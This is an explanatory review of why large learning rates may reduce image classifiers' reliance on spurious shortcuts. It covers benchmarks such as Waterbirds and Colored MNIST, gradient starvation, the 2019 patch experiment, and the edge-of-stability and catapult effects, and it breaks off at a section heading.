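# Large learning rates and spurious shortcuts in image classifiers: the proposed mechanisms and the evidence

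## Shortcuts, core features and the learning rate

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one of a fixed set of classes. Nearly all current classifiers are neural networks, which are long chains of simple arithmetic with adjustable numbers called weights. Training on labelled examples changes the weights until the network's answers match the labels, but it does not constrain which properties of the picture the network uses to match them.

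Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built Waterbirds, a dataset for training networks to tell waterbirds from landbirds. In the training set, 95% of the waterbirds appear in front of water and 95% of the landbirds in front of land. A network that classified only the background would get 95% of those pictures right, but it would label a gull in a bamboo forest a landbird. The background is a spurious feature, or shortcut, because it predicts the class in the training data but stops doing so when the data change. The bird is the core feature, which predicts the class both before and after the change.

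The learning rate sets the size of the training steps. Several studies have found that networks trained with a large learning rate often depend less on shortcuts and more on core features. Researchers have proposed several mechanisms for this, and the evidence for them is uneven.

*Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues, 2025) defines core and spurious features by splitting each input x, with label y, into two parts, x = (xᶜ, xˢ). For the core part, p(xᶜ | y) is the same in training and testing, while for the spurious part, p(xˢ | y) differs. In the bird example, a waterbird is as likely to have a pelican's bill in the test pictures as in the training pictures, but its chance of standing in front of water might drop from 95% to 50%. The background is spurious only because of this change in the data,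 and without the change it would be a good cue.

A training image is shortcut-aligned if the shortcut points to its true class (a gull over the sea) and shortcut-conflicting if the shortcut points to a wrong one (a gull in the forest). The conflicting images are the training set's only evidence against the shortcut, and they are usually rare.

### One training step

The network outputs a raw score, called a logit, for each class. Suppose a picture of a waterbird gets a logit of 3 for "waterbird" and 1 for "landbird". The margin is the right class's lead over the other class, here 2. (Some papers also use "margin" for the distance between an example and the boundary where the network's answer changes.) The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by exponentiating and normalising them, so the probability of "waterbird" is e³/(e³ + e¹) ≈ 0.88. The cross-entropy loss is minus the natural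 logarithm of the right class's probability, here about 0.13. With two classes and margin m, the loss simplifies to ln(1 + e⁻ᵐ).

The gradient of the loss gives the direction and strength of the change in the weights. Each example's contribution scales with one minus the probability of its right class, so an example that the network already classifies with confidence contributes almost nothing:

| Margin | Probability of right class | Loss | Strength of the push |
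|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.993 | 0.007 | 0.007 |
| 2 | 0.881 | 0.127 | 0.119 |
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.693 | 0.500 |
| −2 | 0.119 | 2.127 | 0.881 |
| −5 | 0.007 | 5.007 | 0.993 |

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) draws a random batch of b examples, averages their gradients and moves the weights w a short way downhill:

w(new) = w(old) − η · (1/b) · Σ ∇ℓ(y, f(x))

Here ℓ is the loss, f(x) is the network's output, ∇ℓ is the gradient, and the sum is over the batch. The learning rate, or step size, is η. If a weight is 2.0 and the averaged gradient is 0.5, a learning rate of 0.01 moves the weight to 1.995, and a learning rate of 1 moves it to 1.5.

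Smaller batches make the average gradient noisier. In a training set of four images, the gradients for this weight might be 1, 1, 1 and −1, the last from a conflicting image. Full-batch gradient descent averages all four and gets 0.5 every time. With b = 1, each step uses only one of them, so at η = 0.1 the weight goes from 2.0 to 1.9 in three cases out of four and to 2.1 in the fourth. A larger η increases both the average movement and the noise in the steps.

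Annealing means lowering the learning rate η during training. Sharpness is the largest curvature of the training loss at the current weights. The greater the sharpness, the smaller the steps must be to avoid overshooting.

### The benchmarks

Most of the experiments use a few datasets in which researchers control the shortcut or at least have a label for it. Two of these are recoloured or corrupted versions of the standard collections MNIST (greyscale handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs of ten kinds of object).

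To make Colored MNIST, Nam, Cha and colleagues drew ten colours at random and paired each digit with one (*Learning from Failure*, 2020). Aligned digits appear in their paired colour, with slight random variation, and conflicting digits appear in one of the other nine. Corrupted CIFAR-10 uses ten kinds of image damage, such as snow, fog or pixelation, instead of colours. Nam and colleagues made versions with 0.5%, 1%, 2% and 5% conflicting images, and *Learning Debiased Representation via Disentangled Feature Augmentation* (2021) uses the same percentages. Barsbey and colleagues used 2.5% for Colored MNIST and 10% for Corrupted CIFAR-10, because the latter task is harder.

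*Gradient Starvation* (2020) uses a different dataset that is also called Colored MNIST, with two classes (digits 0 to 4 and 5 to 9) and two colours. A quarter of its labels are deliberately wrong, so a network that uses only shape can reach at most 75% accuracy. Colour matches the label in 80% or 90% of the training images, so any method that maximises training accuracy is likely to use colour. Results on one of the two datasets may not hold on the other.

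Each image in MNIST-CIFAR, or "dominoes", is a digit stacked on top of a photograph. In the original version, from *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020), a zero always appears above a car and a one above a truck, so the digit never conflicts with the photograph. Barsbey and colleagues extended the dataset to ten classes and made the digit conflict with the photograph in 10% of the images.

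Waterbirds and CelebA are closer to ordinary photographs. Sagawa and colleagues made Waterbirds by cutting birds out of one photo collection and pasting them onto backgrounds from another. It has 4,795 training images, only 56 of which show waterbirds on land. CelebA has 162,770 training photographs of celebrities. The task is to tell blond from dark hair, and gender is the shortcut, because only 1,387 photographs show blond men. Barsbey and colleagues call hair colour the shortcut and gender the core feature. This may be a slip, since Nam and colleagues and *Gradient Starvation* both keep the original roles.

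| Benchmark | Core feature | Shortcut | Conflicting share in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST, ten classes | digit shape | digit colour | 0.5% to 5% |
| Colored MNIST, two classes | digit shape (noisy labels) | red or green | 10% and 20% in two subsets |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | object | kind of damage | 0.5% to 10% |
| MNIST-CIFAR | CIFAR-10 photograph | MNIST digit | none, or 10% |
| Waterbirds | bird | background | 5% |
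| CelebA | hair colour | gender | 0.85% (blond men) |

### Two ways to measure the damage

Relying on a shortcut barely lowers accuracy on an ordinary test set, because that set contains the same shortcut as the training set. In experiments by Sagawa and colleagues, a standard network's accuracy on Waterbirds was 97.3% on average but 60.0% on the worst group. On CelebA, the figures were 94.8% and 41.1%.

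Some invented numbers, chosen to reproduce the Waterbirds result, make the gap less mysterious. Spread 1,000 test images over the four combinations of bird and background, roughly in the proportions of the training set:

| Group | Images | Correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 730 | 726 | 99.5% |
| Waterbird on water | 220 | 209 | 95.0% |
| Landbird on water | 40 | 32 | 80.0% |
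| Waterbird on land | 10 | 6 | 60.0% |
| All | 1,000 | 973 | 97.3% |

Misclassifying all ten waterbirds on land would lower average accuracy by only 0.6 points. A network that classified images purely by background would still score 95%.

Worst-group accuracy is the lowest figure in the last column, 60%. Unbiased test accuracy, about 84% for the network in the table, is the accuracy on a test set where the shortcut no longer predicts the class. Nam and colleagues arrange this by giving every combination of class and shortcut equal weight. Colored MNIST has ten digits and ten colours, and only ten of the hundred combinations are aligned, so a network that used only colour would score 10%. Nam and colleagues' ordinary network scored 35.3% with 0.5% conflicting images, and increasing their share to 5% raised its score to 77.6%.

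### Why the shortcut comes first and stays

The network that failed on waterbirds over land had correctly classified all 56 of the training images that showed them. It fitted those images without learning a rule that generalized to new ones. The explanation has to cover both the order in which a network learns features and why it stops learning them.

Nam and colleagues showed that the order in which features are learned matters by swapping the roles of digit and colour. With 1% conflicting images and the digit as the label, the colour shortcut cut unbiased accuracy from 96.4% to 50.3%. When colour was the label and the digit the shortcut, accuracy stayed at essentially 100%. The correlated feature lowered accuracy only when it was the easier one to learn. The training curves are consistent with this. The loss on aligned images fell quickly to near zero, while the loss on conflicting images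 rose before it began to fall.

Simplicity bias is the tendency of trained networks to use the simplest feature that predicts the label. Shah and colleagues defined how simple a feature is by the minimum number of straight pieces in a decision boundary that gets the best possible accuracy from that feature. They then built data with 50 coordinates, each sufficient on its own to predict the label. A single cut separated the classes along one coordinate. Along each of the other 49, the classes alternated in five bands, so separating them took four cuts.

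To find out which coordinates a trained network used, they shuffled a coordinate's values across examples, which destroys its relation to the label. Shuffling the simple coordinate reduced the network's accuracy to chance, while shuffling all 49 others had no effect, even though the same networks learned those coordinates perfectly when the simple one was removed. On MNIST-CIFAR, four standard architectures likewise relied entirely on the digit and not on the vehicle below it.

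A bias toward simple features can also help. In *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks*, Chang, Wang and Sun (2025) adjusted the strength of this bias in CLIP models, large networks that match images to text, and found that a stronger bias was associated with better accuracy on some shifted test sets. The simple features presumably stayed predictive under those shifts, whereas shortcut benchmarks are designed to make the simple feature unreliable.

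The amount of data also affects which feature a network learns. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) proposes that a network behaves as if it were minimising the length of a message, which contains the bits needed to describe a rule plus the extra bits per training image that the rule's errors require. If the background rule takes 100 bits to describe and adds half a bit per image, while the bird rule takes 1,100 bits and adds nothing per image, the background rule gives the shorter message up to 2,000 images and the bird rule does after that. On a variant of Colored MNIST, trained networks switched features in the order this account predicts. Under this account, more data can also hurt, once there is enough that using a complicated but unreliable cue shortens the message.

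None of this explains why a network that has learned the shortcut fails to add the core feature later. Gradient starvation is one possible explanation. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the term for the way frequent features slow the learning of rare ones, and *Gradient Starvation* analysed the effect for the cross-entropy loss. Suppose colour alone has given an aligned digit a margin of 5. By the table above, that image now contributes less than 1% of its maximum gradient. The gradient to the weights that could respond to the digit's shape is just as weak, because the loss is already nearly zero.

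The formal result concerns very wide networks, whose output behaves like a linear function of the weights during training. Let s₁ and s₂ be the strengths of two weakly coupled features, with s₁² > s₂², and let z₂* be the network's response to the second feature at the end of training. Then dz₂*/ds₁² < 0, which means that strengthening the stronger feature reduces the network's final response to the weaker one.

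If this is right, keeping the logits small should stop the gradients from vanishing. *Gradient Starvation* tests this with a penalty on the squared logits. Test accuracy rose from 23.7% to 68.4% on the two-class Colored MNIST, and worst-group accuracy rose from 40.4% to 83.2% on CelebA. The penalised network still learned colour, but it also learned shape. These figures somewhat overstate the method's benefit, because the Colored MNIST runs were tuned with access to the test data and the CelebA version has four settings to tune. They are still fairly strong evidence for the mechanism.

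### When the core feature predicts perfectly

Some shortcut learning is easy to explain because the core feature doesn't fully predict the label. In the two-class Colored MNIST, predicting from shape alone gets a quarter of the labels wrong, and colour adds information. But a bird's body determines whether it is a waterbird. Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization*, asked why classifiers fail even when the core feature is fully predictive. They studied linear classifiers on such tasks, with a shortcut that takes two values, +1 and −1, and found two causes of failure.

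One mechanism is geometric. If gradient descent runs indefinitely on separable data, it approaches the max-margin classifier, the one with the smallest weights that still gives every training example a margin of at least 1. In experiments on features computed from MNIST and CIFAR-10, Nagarajan and colleagues observed that fitting more examples takes larger weights. They assumed this pattern without explaining it. Under this assumption, separating all the images by the core feature takes larger weights than separating only the few that conflict with the shortcut. The max-margin classifier therefore relies on the shortcut for the majority and uses a small core component for the rest.

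By their bound, the weight on the shortcut is at least 1 − 2√r, where r is the size of the core weights needed for the conflicting examples alone, divided by the size needed for all examples. If r = 0.04, the weight is at least 0.6. Flipping the shortcut on an aligned image then reduces its margin by at least 2 × 0.6 = 1.2, so an image with a margin of 1 drops to −0.2 or below and is misclassified.

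The other cause is statistical, and it operates even where the max-margin classifier ignores the shortcut, as in a toy dataset with four distinct points. At the start of training, all examples have about the same loss, so the first steps follow the unweighted average of their gradients. If a fraction p of the examples is aligned, that average pushes the shortcut weight by 2p − 1, or 0.9 when p = 0.95. Later gradients counteract this push, but they are smaller by then. The shortcut's share of the output falls in proportion to 1/ln t, where t is training time, so going from t = 1,000 to t = 1,000,000 only halves it.

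To isolate this effect in real networks, Nagarajan and colleagues took a balanced dataset and duplicated its aligned images until they outnumbered the conflicting ones ten to one. Duplicating images doesn't change the geometry of the data, but networks trained on the duplicated set still depended more on the shortcut, on both an MNIST and a CIFAR-10 task.

### Why a larger step should not help

On these accounts, a large learning rate looks like a poor remedy for shortcuts. If networks learn the easiest feature first, larger steps should make them learn it sooner. In the equations of *Gradient Starvation*, the learning rate η multiplies the entire expression for the rate of change, so it affects how fast training reaches its end point but not where that point is.

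Some early experiments were also discouraging. Shah and colleagues trained networks on data where the simple coordinate predicted the label correctly 95% of the time and the complex coordinates always did. They searched over learning rate, batch size, momentum (which carries part of each step over into the next) and weight decay (a penalty on large weights), and chose the settings with the highest accuracy on held-out data. A setting that led the network to use the complex features would have had clearly higher accuracy, but none did, and test accuracy stayed at about 95%. They noted that this does not rule out a fix through SGD. Sagawa and colleagues had already chosen the highest learning rates at which their training remained stable, and their networks still had accuracies of only 60.0% and 41.1% on the worst groups.

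Yet Barsbey and colleagues report that large learning rates consistently made networks more robust to shortcuts across many datasets and architectures. One clue is that the equations without η describe infinitely small steps, while real steps are finite. Smith, Dherin and colleagues (2021), in *On the Origin of Implicit Regularization in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, proved that with small but finite steps the average path of SGD follows a modified loss, which adds a penalty on the size of the minibatch gradients to the original loss. For small batches, the penalty grows in proportion to η/b. This is an example of implicit regularisation, a preference among solutions that comes from the training procedure rather than from the loss itself. The learning rate can therefore influence where training ends up, though the theorem doesn't show whether this favours the core feature or the shortcut.

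## The 2019 patch experiment on the order in which patterns are learned

Li, Wei and Ma (2019), in *Towards Explaining the Regularization Effect of Initial Large Learning Rate*, gave an early example of the learning rate changing which patterns a network relies on, not only how fast it learns them. They first trained a WideResNet, a standard image classifier, on CIFAR-10 with an initial learning rate of 0.1 and again with 0.01, lowering both rates at epochs 60, 120 and 150 (an epoch is one pass through the training set). Until epoch 60, the network with the smaller rate did better on both training and validation images. Soon after the first reduction, the network with the larger rate overtook it, and it finished with 90.4% accuracy, compared with 84.9% for the smaller rate.

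Li and colleagues explain this by the order in which the networks learn patterns. Both networks eventually fit the training set, but the patterns a network fits first affect how many examples it has left to learn the others from.

### Two kinds of pattern

The 2019 paper uses artificial data built from two patterns, called P and Q. An example can contain either pattern or both.

P is easy to fit but hard to generalise. It consists of random points in d dimensions, split into two classes by a flat boundary with a narrow gap. A linear classifier can separate the classes, but the points vary in all d dimensions and only one of these determines the label, so finding the right boundary takes many examples. With too few, many wrong boundaries fit those examples equally well.

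Q is hard for a simple classifier to fit but easy to generalise. It has only three directions, z − ζ, z and z + ζ, where ζ is very short compared with z. The middle one has the label +1 and its two neighbours have the label −1. No linear classifier can separate a point from neighbours on both sides of it. A network that does separate them needs few examples, because every new example is one of the same three directions at a different length. A neural network trained with small steps, however, fits Q very quickly.

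In the informal version of the result, 20% of the examples contain only P, 20% contain only Q, and 60% contain both. A network with a large initial learning rate learns P first, from the 80% of examples that contain it, and learns Q after annealing. A network with a small learning rate learns Q first and then learns P from only the 20% of examples without Q. With 10,000 training examples, the first network learns P from 8,000 examples and the second from 2,000.

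### How the step size changes the order

To simplify the mathematics, Li and colleagues computed the gradient over the whole training set and added Gaussian noise to it at every step, in place of minibatch noise. The learning rate multiplies both the gradient and the noise. With a learning rate ten times as large, covering the same distance takes a tenth as many steps, but the noise in each step has a hundred times the variance, so the total variance is ten times as large.

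This noise interferes with learning Q because it moves the bends in the network's output. Each unit in the network is a ReLU, which outputs zero for a negative input and passes a positive input through unchanged, so it adds one bend. Let g be the network's score for Q. If there is no bend near the three points, their scores lie on a straight line and g(z + ζ) + g(z − ζ) = 2g(z). A correct classifier needs a positive score for z and negative scores for both neighbours, which is impossible under this equation. The network therefore needs bends in the tiny gaps between the points, but the noise from large steps keeps moving them away. Li and colleagues proved that before annealing, the two sides of the equation differ by at most about d^(−1/4), ignoring logarithmic factors. The network can still learn P because P's boundary is flat and can be represented with bends in many different places.

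In the theorem, annealing happens when the training loss is only slightly above q ln 2, where q is the share of examples that contain only Q. The loss at a margin of zero is ln 2, so by then the network has fitted the examples that contain P and is still at chance on those that contain only Q. The bends hardly move during the smaller steps that follow, and the network can then fit Q while keeping what it has learned about P.

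If the learning rate is small from the start, the network fits Q almost at once. It then learns little about P from the 60% of examples that contain both patterns. This is gradient starvation, but now it is caused by Q, the pattern that a simple classifier could not fit.

The formal theorem uses more extreme proportions. The training set has N = d/κ² examples, where κ is a small number, and a fraction p ≈ κ²/2 of them, or about d/2 examples, contain only P. This is too few to locate a boundary in d dimensions. The network with the small learning rate misclassifies a constant fraction of the test examples that contain only P, so its total error is at least of order p. With the large initial rate, the error is at most of order pκ, up to a logarithmic factor. If κ = 0.1, there are 100 training examples per dimension, about 0.5% of them contain only P, and the large initial rate reduces the error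 about tenfold, ignoring constants and the logarithm.

In a review that the NeurIPS 2019 conference published with the paper, an anonymous reviewer pointed out that the result seems to depend on examples with only P being rare. If they were common, a network with a small learning rate could learn P from them alone.

### The patch on CIFAR-10

Li and colleagues then tested the idea on photographs. They added a patch of 7 × 7 pixels to the centre of CIFAR-10 images, with the photograph serving as P and the patch as Q. All the patches shared a random base pattern z. For each class they also drew a much fainter pattern ζ, and each patch was either z + ζ or z − ζ, using the ζ for that image's class. Averaged over the two signs, the patch is z for every class, so the patches are of little use to a linear classifier. They also vary little, so a flexible network can easily memorise them.

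Of the 50,000 training images, 10,000 never had a patch. Each time one of the other 40,000 was used in training, the network saw the patch alone with probability 0.2 and the photograph with its patch with probability 0.8. Overall, 20% of the images it saw were photographs without a patch, 16% were patches alone, and 64% were photographs with a patch.

All the networks were WideResNets trained for 60 epochs. One started with a learning rate of 0.1, which dropped to 0.004 at epoch 30. The other two used 0.004 throughout, and one of them had random noise added before each ReLU. Li and colleagues reduced this noise to almost nothing after epoch 30. The network with the small learning rate and no added noise learned the patch very quickly. The other two learned it only after epoch 30.

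For comparison, they also trained networks without any patches, on either 10,000 or all 50,000 photographs:

| Training | Clean photographs | Photographs with patches | Clean, trained on 10,000 without patches | Clean, trained on 50,000 without patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1, then 0.004 | 87.6% | 95.4% | 76% | 90% |
| 0.004 throughout | 69.9% | 92.8% | 65% | 83% |
| 0.004 with added noise | 81.4% | 94.4% | | |

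The gap of 17.7 points in the first column overstates the effect of the patch, because the large initial rate also did better without patches. A fairer measure is the accuracy each network lost when most of its training photographs had patches, which was about 13 points with the small rate and about 2.4 with the large initial rate. After training with patches, the small-rate network also scored much closer to its result from 10,000 clean photographs than to its result from 50,000, as we'd expect if it had learned to recognise objects mostly from the 10,000 photographs that never had a patch.

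The run with added noise supports the proposed mechanism more directly. Its learning rate never exceeded 0.004, yet it recovered nearly two-thirds of the gap on clean photographs. But not all of this gain has to do with the patch, because added noise also raised the accuracy of a network trained at a small learning rate on ordinary CIFAR-10, from 84.9% to 89.7%.

The experiment shows that the effect can happen in a realistic network, but it gives little evidence of how common the effect is. Li and colleagues had to tune the strength of the patch, since otherwise both networks might ignore it or both might overfit to it. They also tested the networks only on photographs with no patch, photographs with the right patch, and patches alone. The network with the large initial rate did learn the patch after annealing, so it too might have misclassified a frog with a truck's patch.

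### Later tests of the learning order

In the closest parallel experiment, You, Wang and colleagues also trained a WideResNet, using a ten-class dataset they built for *How Does Learning Rate Decay Help Modern Neural Networks?* (2019). Half the examples contained simple patterns (ten per class) and half contained complex ones (a hundred per class). With a large initial learning rate, the network learned the simple patterns quickly and gained most of its accuracy on the complex ones after annealing. This agrees with the order that Li and colleagues proposed, although the two papers define complexity differently.

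But a small constant learning rate reached roughly the same final accuracy. The large initial rate had an advantage only once You and colleagues made 10% of the data noisy, and they traced this advantage to the network memorising less of the noise. They offered this as an alternative to Li and colleagues' explanation, but the two may be compatible. In the dataset without noise, no example contained both a simple and a complex pattern, so learning one could not use up the examples needed to learn the other. Li and colleagues' theory gives no reason to expect a large initial rate to have an advantage in that case.

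Li and colleagues' account also depends on the training set being limited. With unlimited fresh data, a network that learned P from only a fifth of its examples would still eventually see enough of those examples. Vyas, Morwani and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Implicit Bias*, found results consistent with this. When they trained networks repeatedly on the same data, smaller and hence noisier batches often gave better final results. When the data were fresh, or nearly so, larger batches did better at every number of steps. This evidence is indirect because they varied the batch size rather than the learning rate.

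Some further evidence suggests that networks can memorise before they generalise. In *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* (2026), networks trained on modular arithmetic with some wrong labels fitted the wrong labels faster than the right ones. A similar early order appeared on MNIST with full-batch training, where no minibatch noise could interfere. Unlike a patch, though, a wrong label contains no pattern that the network could generalise.

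The benefit of large steps may not always require noise or a network with many separate solutions, although Li and colleagues' argument relies on both. Nakkiran (2020), in *Learning Rate Annealing Can Provably Help Generalization, Even for Convex Problems*, found a similar benefit in a linear regression with two weights and three training examples. Usually two of the three examples concern the same weight, so the training loss is steeper in that direction. Small steps fit that weight first and leave most of the remaining error in the other. Large steps bounce across the steep direction while they fit the other weight, and annealing (lowering the learning rate) then lets the steep direction settle. If training stops at the same small training loss in both cases, large steps followed by annealing give about half the test loss of small steps. *On the Benefits of Large Learning Rates for Kernel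 Methods* (2022) also reports a benefit with plain gradient descent and no randomness. Nakkiran regards his result as compatible with that of Li and colleagues, and real networks may well involve both mechanisms.

*Can Stability be Detrimental?* (2024) found that keeping the learning rate high for longer at the start of training improved generalisation on a small subset of CIFAR-10.

### Coloured digits and bird backgrounds

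Like a shortcut, the patch predicts the class during training and is missing from the clean test photographs. Unlike the patch, the usual benchmark shortcuts are easy to fit. A network doesn't need carefully placed bends to tell a red digit from a green one, so the noise from large steps should not prevent it from learning colour. Barsbey and colleagues also assume that, at any learning rate, networks learn simple shortcuts before more complex core features.

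| Pattern | Can a simple classifier fit it? | Examples needed | Expected effect of large, noisy steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| P, or the photograph | comparatively easily | many | learned first |
| Q, or the patch | no | few | delayed until annealing |
| Digit colour | yes | few | learned early anyway |
| Digit shape, when colour is the shortcut | less easily than colour | more than for colour | no head start over colour |

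Taken literally, Li and colleagues' account does not predict that a large learning rate will help with coloured digits. The network should learn colour early at any learning rate, and gradient starvation should then hold back the learning of shape. If shape is harder to fit than colour, the extra noise from a large learning rate would, if anything, delay it further. The same reasoning applies to birds and backgrounds, as long as the background is easier to fit than the bird. If large learning rates help on these benchmarks, the reason must be something other than a delay in learning the shortcut.

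A shortcut pasted onto a photograph does not necessarily behave like Li and colleagues' patch. In *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025) blended an MNIST digit, chosen as a simple cue, into the corner of each CIFAR-10 image and made it match the class in at least 15 out of 16 images. By swapping parts of networks trained with and without the shortcut, they found that the early layers contributed to its effect mainly by encoding it, and the deeper layers mainly by losing core features. An easy shortcut can therefore also crowd out the core feature, as the patch did, but the explanation for why large steps would prevent this does not apply to the digit.

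The account may still apply to the conflicting images. A network presumably needs finely placed bends to memorise the 56 waterbirds on land one by one, and large steps could disrupt those bends. The network would then keep misclassifying these images, and their gradients would stay large. The results of You et al. on noisy data give this some support, but their dataset had no shortcut.

A later theory defines the two features in a way that suits backgrounds better. *Benign Oscillation of Stochastic Gradient Descent with Large Learning Rates* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2023) models data in which every example contains a weak feature, which the paper compares to the shape of an object. Some examples also contain a strong feature, comparable to a background, which is a longer vector. A two-layer network trained with a small learning rate fits the data using the strong feature and learns little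 of the weak one, so it fails on test examples that have only the weak feature.

With a large learning rate, the network's output keeps overshooting the correct value and swinging back. Lu and colleagues proved that the effects of these swings on the weak feature add up over time instead of cancelling out, so the network eventually learns that feature. Their analysis uses ordinary SGD that cycles through the examples in a fixed order, without the artificial noise that Li and colleagues added, so the benefit comes from the oscillation. The analysis also uses squared error instead of cross-entropy loss and assumes that the strong feature never points to the wrong class.

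## Opposing signals and loss spikes when steps are too large for the curvature

The oscillation in Lu and colleagues' model has a general cause: a gradient step can be too long for the curvature of the loss. For a single weight x and the loss ½cx², which has curvature c everywhere, the limit is easy to work out. The gradient is cx, so one step with learning rate η gives

x(new) = x − ηcx = (1 − ηc)x

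Each step multiplies the distance from the minimum by 1 − ηc, where η is the learning rate and c is the curvature. If ηc is between 1 and 2, this factor is between −1 and 0, so the weight overshoots the minimum but ends up closer to it. If ηc is above 2, each step lands farther away on the other side. Gradient descent is therefore stable only for learning rates below 2/c. A rate of 0.1 is stable for curvature below 20, and a rate of 0.001 is stable for curvature below 2,000.

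With many weights, each principal direction of curvature behaves like a separate one-weight problem, and the steepest direction determines the largest stable learning rate. Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021) illustrate this in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* with a bowl that has curvature 20 in one direction and 1 in the other. At a learning rate of 0.09, each step multiplies the error in the steep direction by −0.8, and descent converges. At 0.11, the multiplier is −1.2, so the error in that direction grows about sixfold in ten steps while the error in the shallow direction keeps shrinking. In an image classifier, the unstable direction may correspond to the use of one feature.

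### Sharpness rises until it meets the limit

A network's curvature changes as its weights change. Cohen and colleagues trained networks with full-batch gradient descent and found that the sharpness keeps rising while it is below 2/η, a tendency they call progressive sharpening. In a VGG network, a standard image classifier, training on CIFAR-10 with extremely small steps raised the sharpness from 6.3 to a peak of 2,227.6. Somewhere on that path, the sharpness would reach 2/η for any learning rate above about 0.0009. For a rate of 0.1, it would do so at only 20.

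Networks that reach the limit usually don't diverge. In one run on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images, the learning rate was 0.01, so the limit on sharpness was 200. Once the sharpness passed 200, the weights began to swing back and forth along the sharpest direction. The swings grew for about 215 steps before the training loss spiked. The loss then continued to fall unevenly, while the sharpness stayed at or just above 200. Cohen and colleagues named this regime the edge of stability. When they cut the learning rate from 2/200 to 2/300 partway through another run, the sharpness immediately started rising again and stopped at the new limit of 300, which shows that the step size had been holding it down.

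*The Origin of Edge of Stability* (2026) treats 2/η as a universal threshold for full-batch descent. The reason networks sharpen is less clear. *Self-Stabilization* (2022) assumed progressive sharpening without explaining its cause, and *A Journey to the Edge of Stability* (2026) still lists this as a gap in the earlier work. Cohen and colleagues do not claim that sharpness is related to generalisation.

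An earlier account concerns ordinary SGD. Jastrzębski, Szymczak and colleagues (2020), in *The Break-Even Point on Optimization Trajectories of Deep Neural Networks*, argue that the sharpness grows quickly at the start of training until SGD is only just stable, which they call the break-even point. In their simplified model, SGD with batch size b is stable along the sharpest direction if

(1 − ηc)² + η²s²(N − b)/(b(N − 1)) ≤ 1

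Here c is the sharpness, N is the number of training examples, and s is the standard deviation of the curvature across examples. With the full batch, b = N, the second term vanishes and the limit is again 2/η. Smaller batches lower the limit; if η = 0.1, s = 50 and N = 50,000, a batch size of 32 reduces it from 20 to about 14.7.

Jastrzębski and colleagues conjecture that SGD never enters sharper regions after the break-even point, so the learning rate at the very start would limit which solutions the network can reach later. They trained a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10 five times at each of two learning rates, and sharpness peaked higher at 0.001 than at 0.01. This doesn't show whether a large initial rate encourages or discourages shortcuts, because that depends on which features make the loss sharp.

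### How a spike lowers the curvature

Lewkowycz, Bahri and colleagues (2020), in *The large learning rate phase of deep learning*, explain how a network can recover from steps that are too large. The smallest version of their model has one weight u in the first layer and one weight v in the second. It receives the input 1, its output is uv, and the correct output is 0, so the loss is ½(uv)². The gradient is (uv)v for the first weight and (uv)u for the second. With a learning rate of 1, each step is

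u(new) = u − (uv)v
v(new) = v − (uv)u

With initial values u = 1.6 and v = 0.5, the output is 0.8. The first step gives u = 1.6 − 0.8 × 0.5 = 1.2 and v = 0.5 − 0.8 × 1.6 = −0.78.

| Step | u | v | Output uv | Loss | u² + v² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.60 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.32 | 2.81 |
| 1 | 1.20 | −0.78 | −0.94 | 0.44 | 2.05 |
| 2 | 0.47 | 0.34 | 0.16 | 0.013 | 0.34 |

The loss is zero wherever u or v is zero, and at those points the sharpness is exactly u² + v². Elsewhere the sum is only an approximate measure of it. At a rate of 1 the limit is 2, so the starting value of 2.81 is too high, and the first step overshoots zero by more than the original error. But the same step also reduces u² + v². Writing f for the output and λ for u² + v², the two updates combine into

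f(new) = f(1 − λ + f²)
λ(new) = λ − f²(4 − λ)

As long as the learning rate is below 4/λ, where λ is the curvature, every step reduces λ, and the reduction is larger when the output is further from zero. The growing error thus lowers the curvature until the steps are no longer too large. Lewkowycz and colleagues call this the catapult effect. In their model of a wide linear network, it occurs for learning rates between 2/λ₀ and 4/λ₀, where λ₀ is the curvature at the start of training, and larger rates make training diverge. In their experiments with ReLU networks, the upper limit was closer to 12/λ₀.

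Very small steps keep u² − v² constant, here at 2.31, so the weights would have reached v = 0 and u ≈ 1.52, where the curvature is 2.31. That minimum is unstable at a learning rate of 1. The large steps instead lead to a minimum with a curvature of about 0.1. *The Map Behind the Flow* (2026) analyses the same effect in models with two factors, where the oscillation of finite steps directly shrinks the imbalance between layers that infinitely small steps would preserve.

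A milder version of this process repeats at the edge of stability. *Edge Flow* (2026) describes a cycle in which the oscillations grow when the curvature is above 2/η and move the weights towards lower curvature. Once the curvature is below 2/η, the oscillations die down and progressive sharpening resumes. A rough calculation shows why oscillations move the weights towards lower curvature. If the weights swing a distance a to either side of a valley floor with curvature c, the average loss is about ½a²c higher than on the floor, so moving to a flatter part of the valley reduces this extra loss.

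These calculations involve no randomness. A catapult needs only steps of finite size, whereas Li and colleagues' explanation needed noise to keep the bends in the network's output moving. Consistent with this, Lewkowycz and colleagues found that a ReLU network trained with full-batch descent on 512 MNIST digits was most accurate at learning rates above the critical value of 2/λ.

Their other results on accuracy are mixed. Given a fixed number of steps, a convolutional network and a WideResNet on CIFAR-10 both did best above the critical rate, but this comparison favours large rates because small steps may not get far enough. When they instead kept the learning rate times the number of steps the same for every run and then lowered the rate, the WideResNet still did best above the critical rate. The convolutional network did about equally well at all rates up to the maximum, and its accuracy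 was unrelated to curvature. These experiments all used squared error. *Implicit bias of deep linear networks in the large learning rate phase* (2020) also found catapults in linear networks trained with the logistic loss, where they could give the best generalisation without SGD.

### Images that push the network in opposite directions

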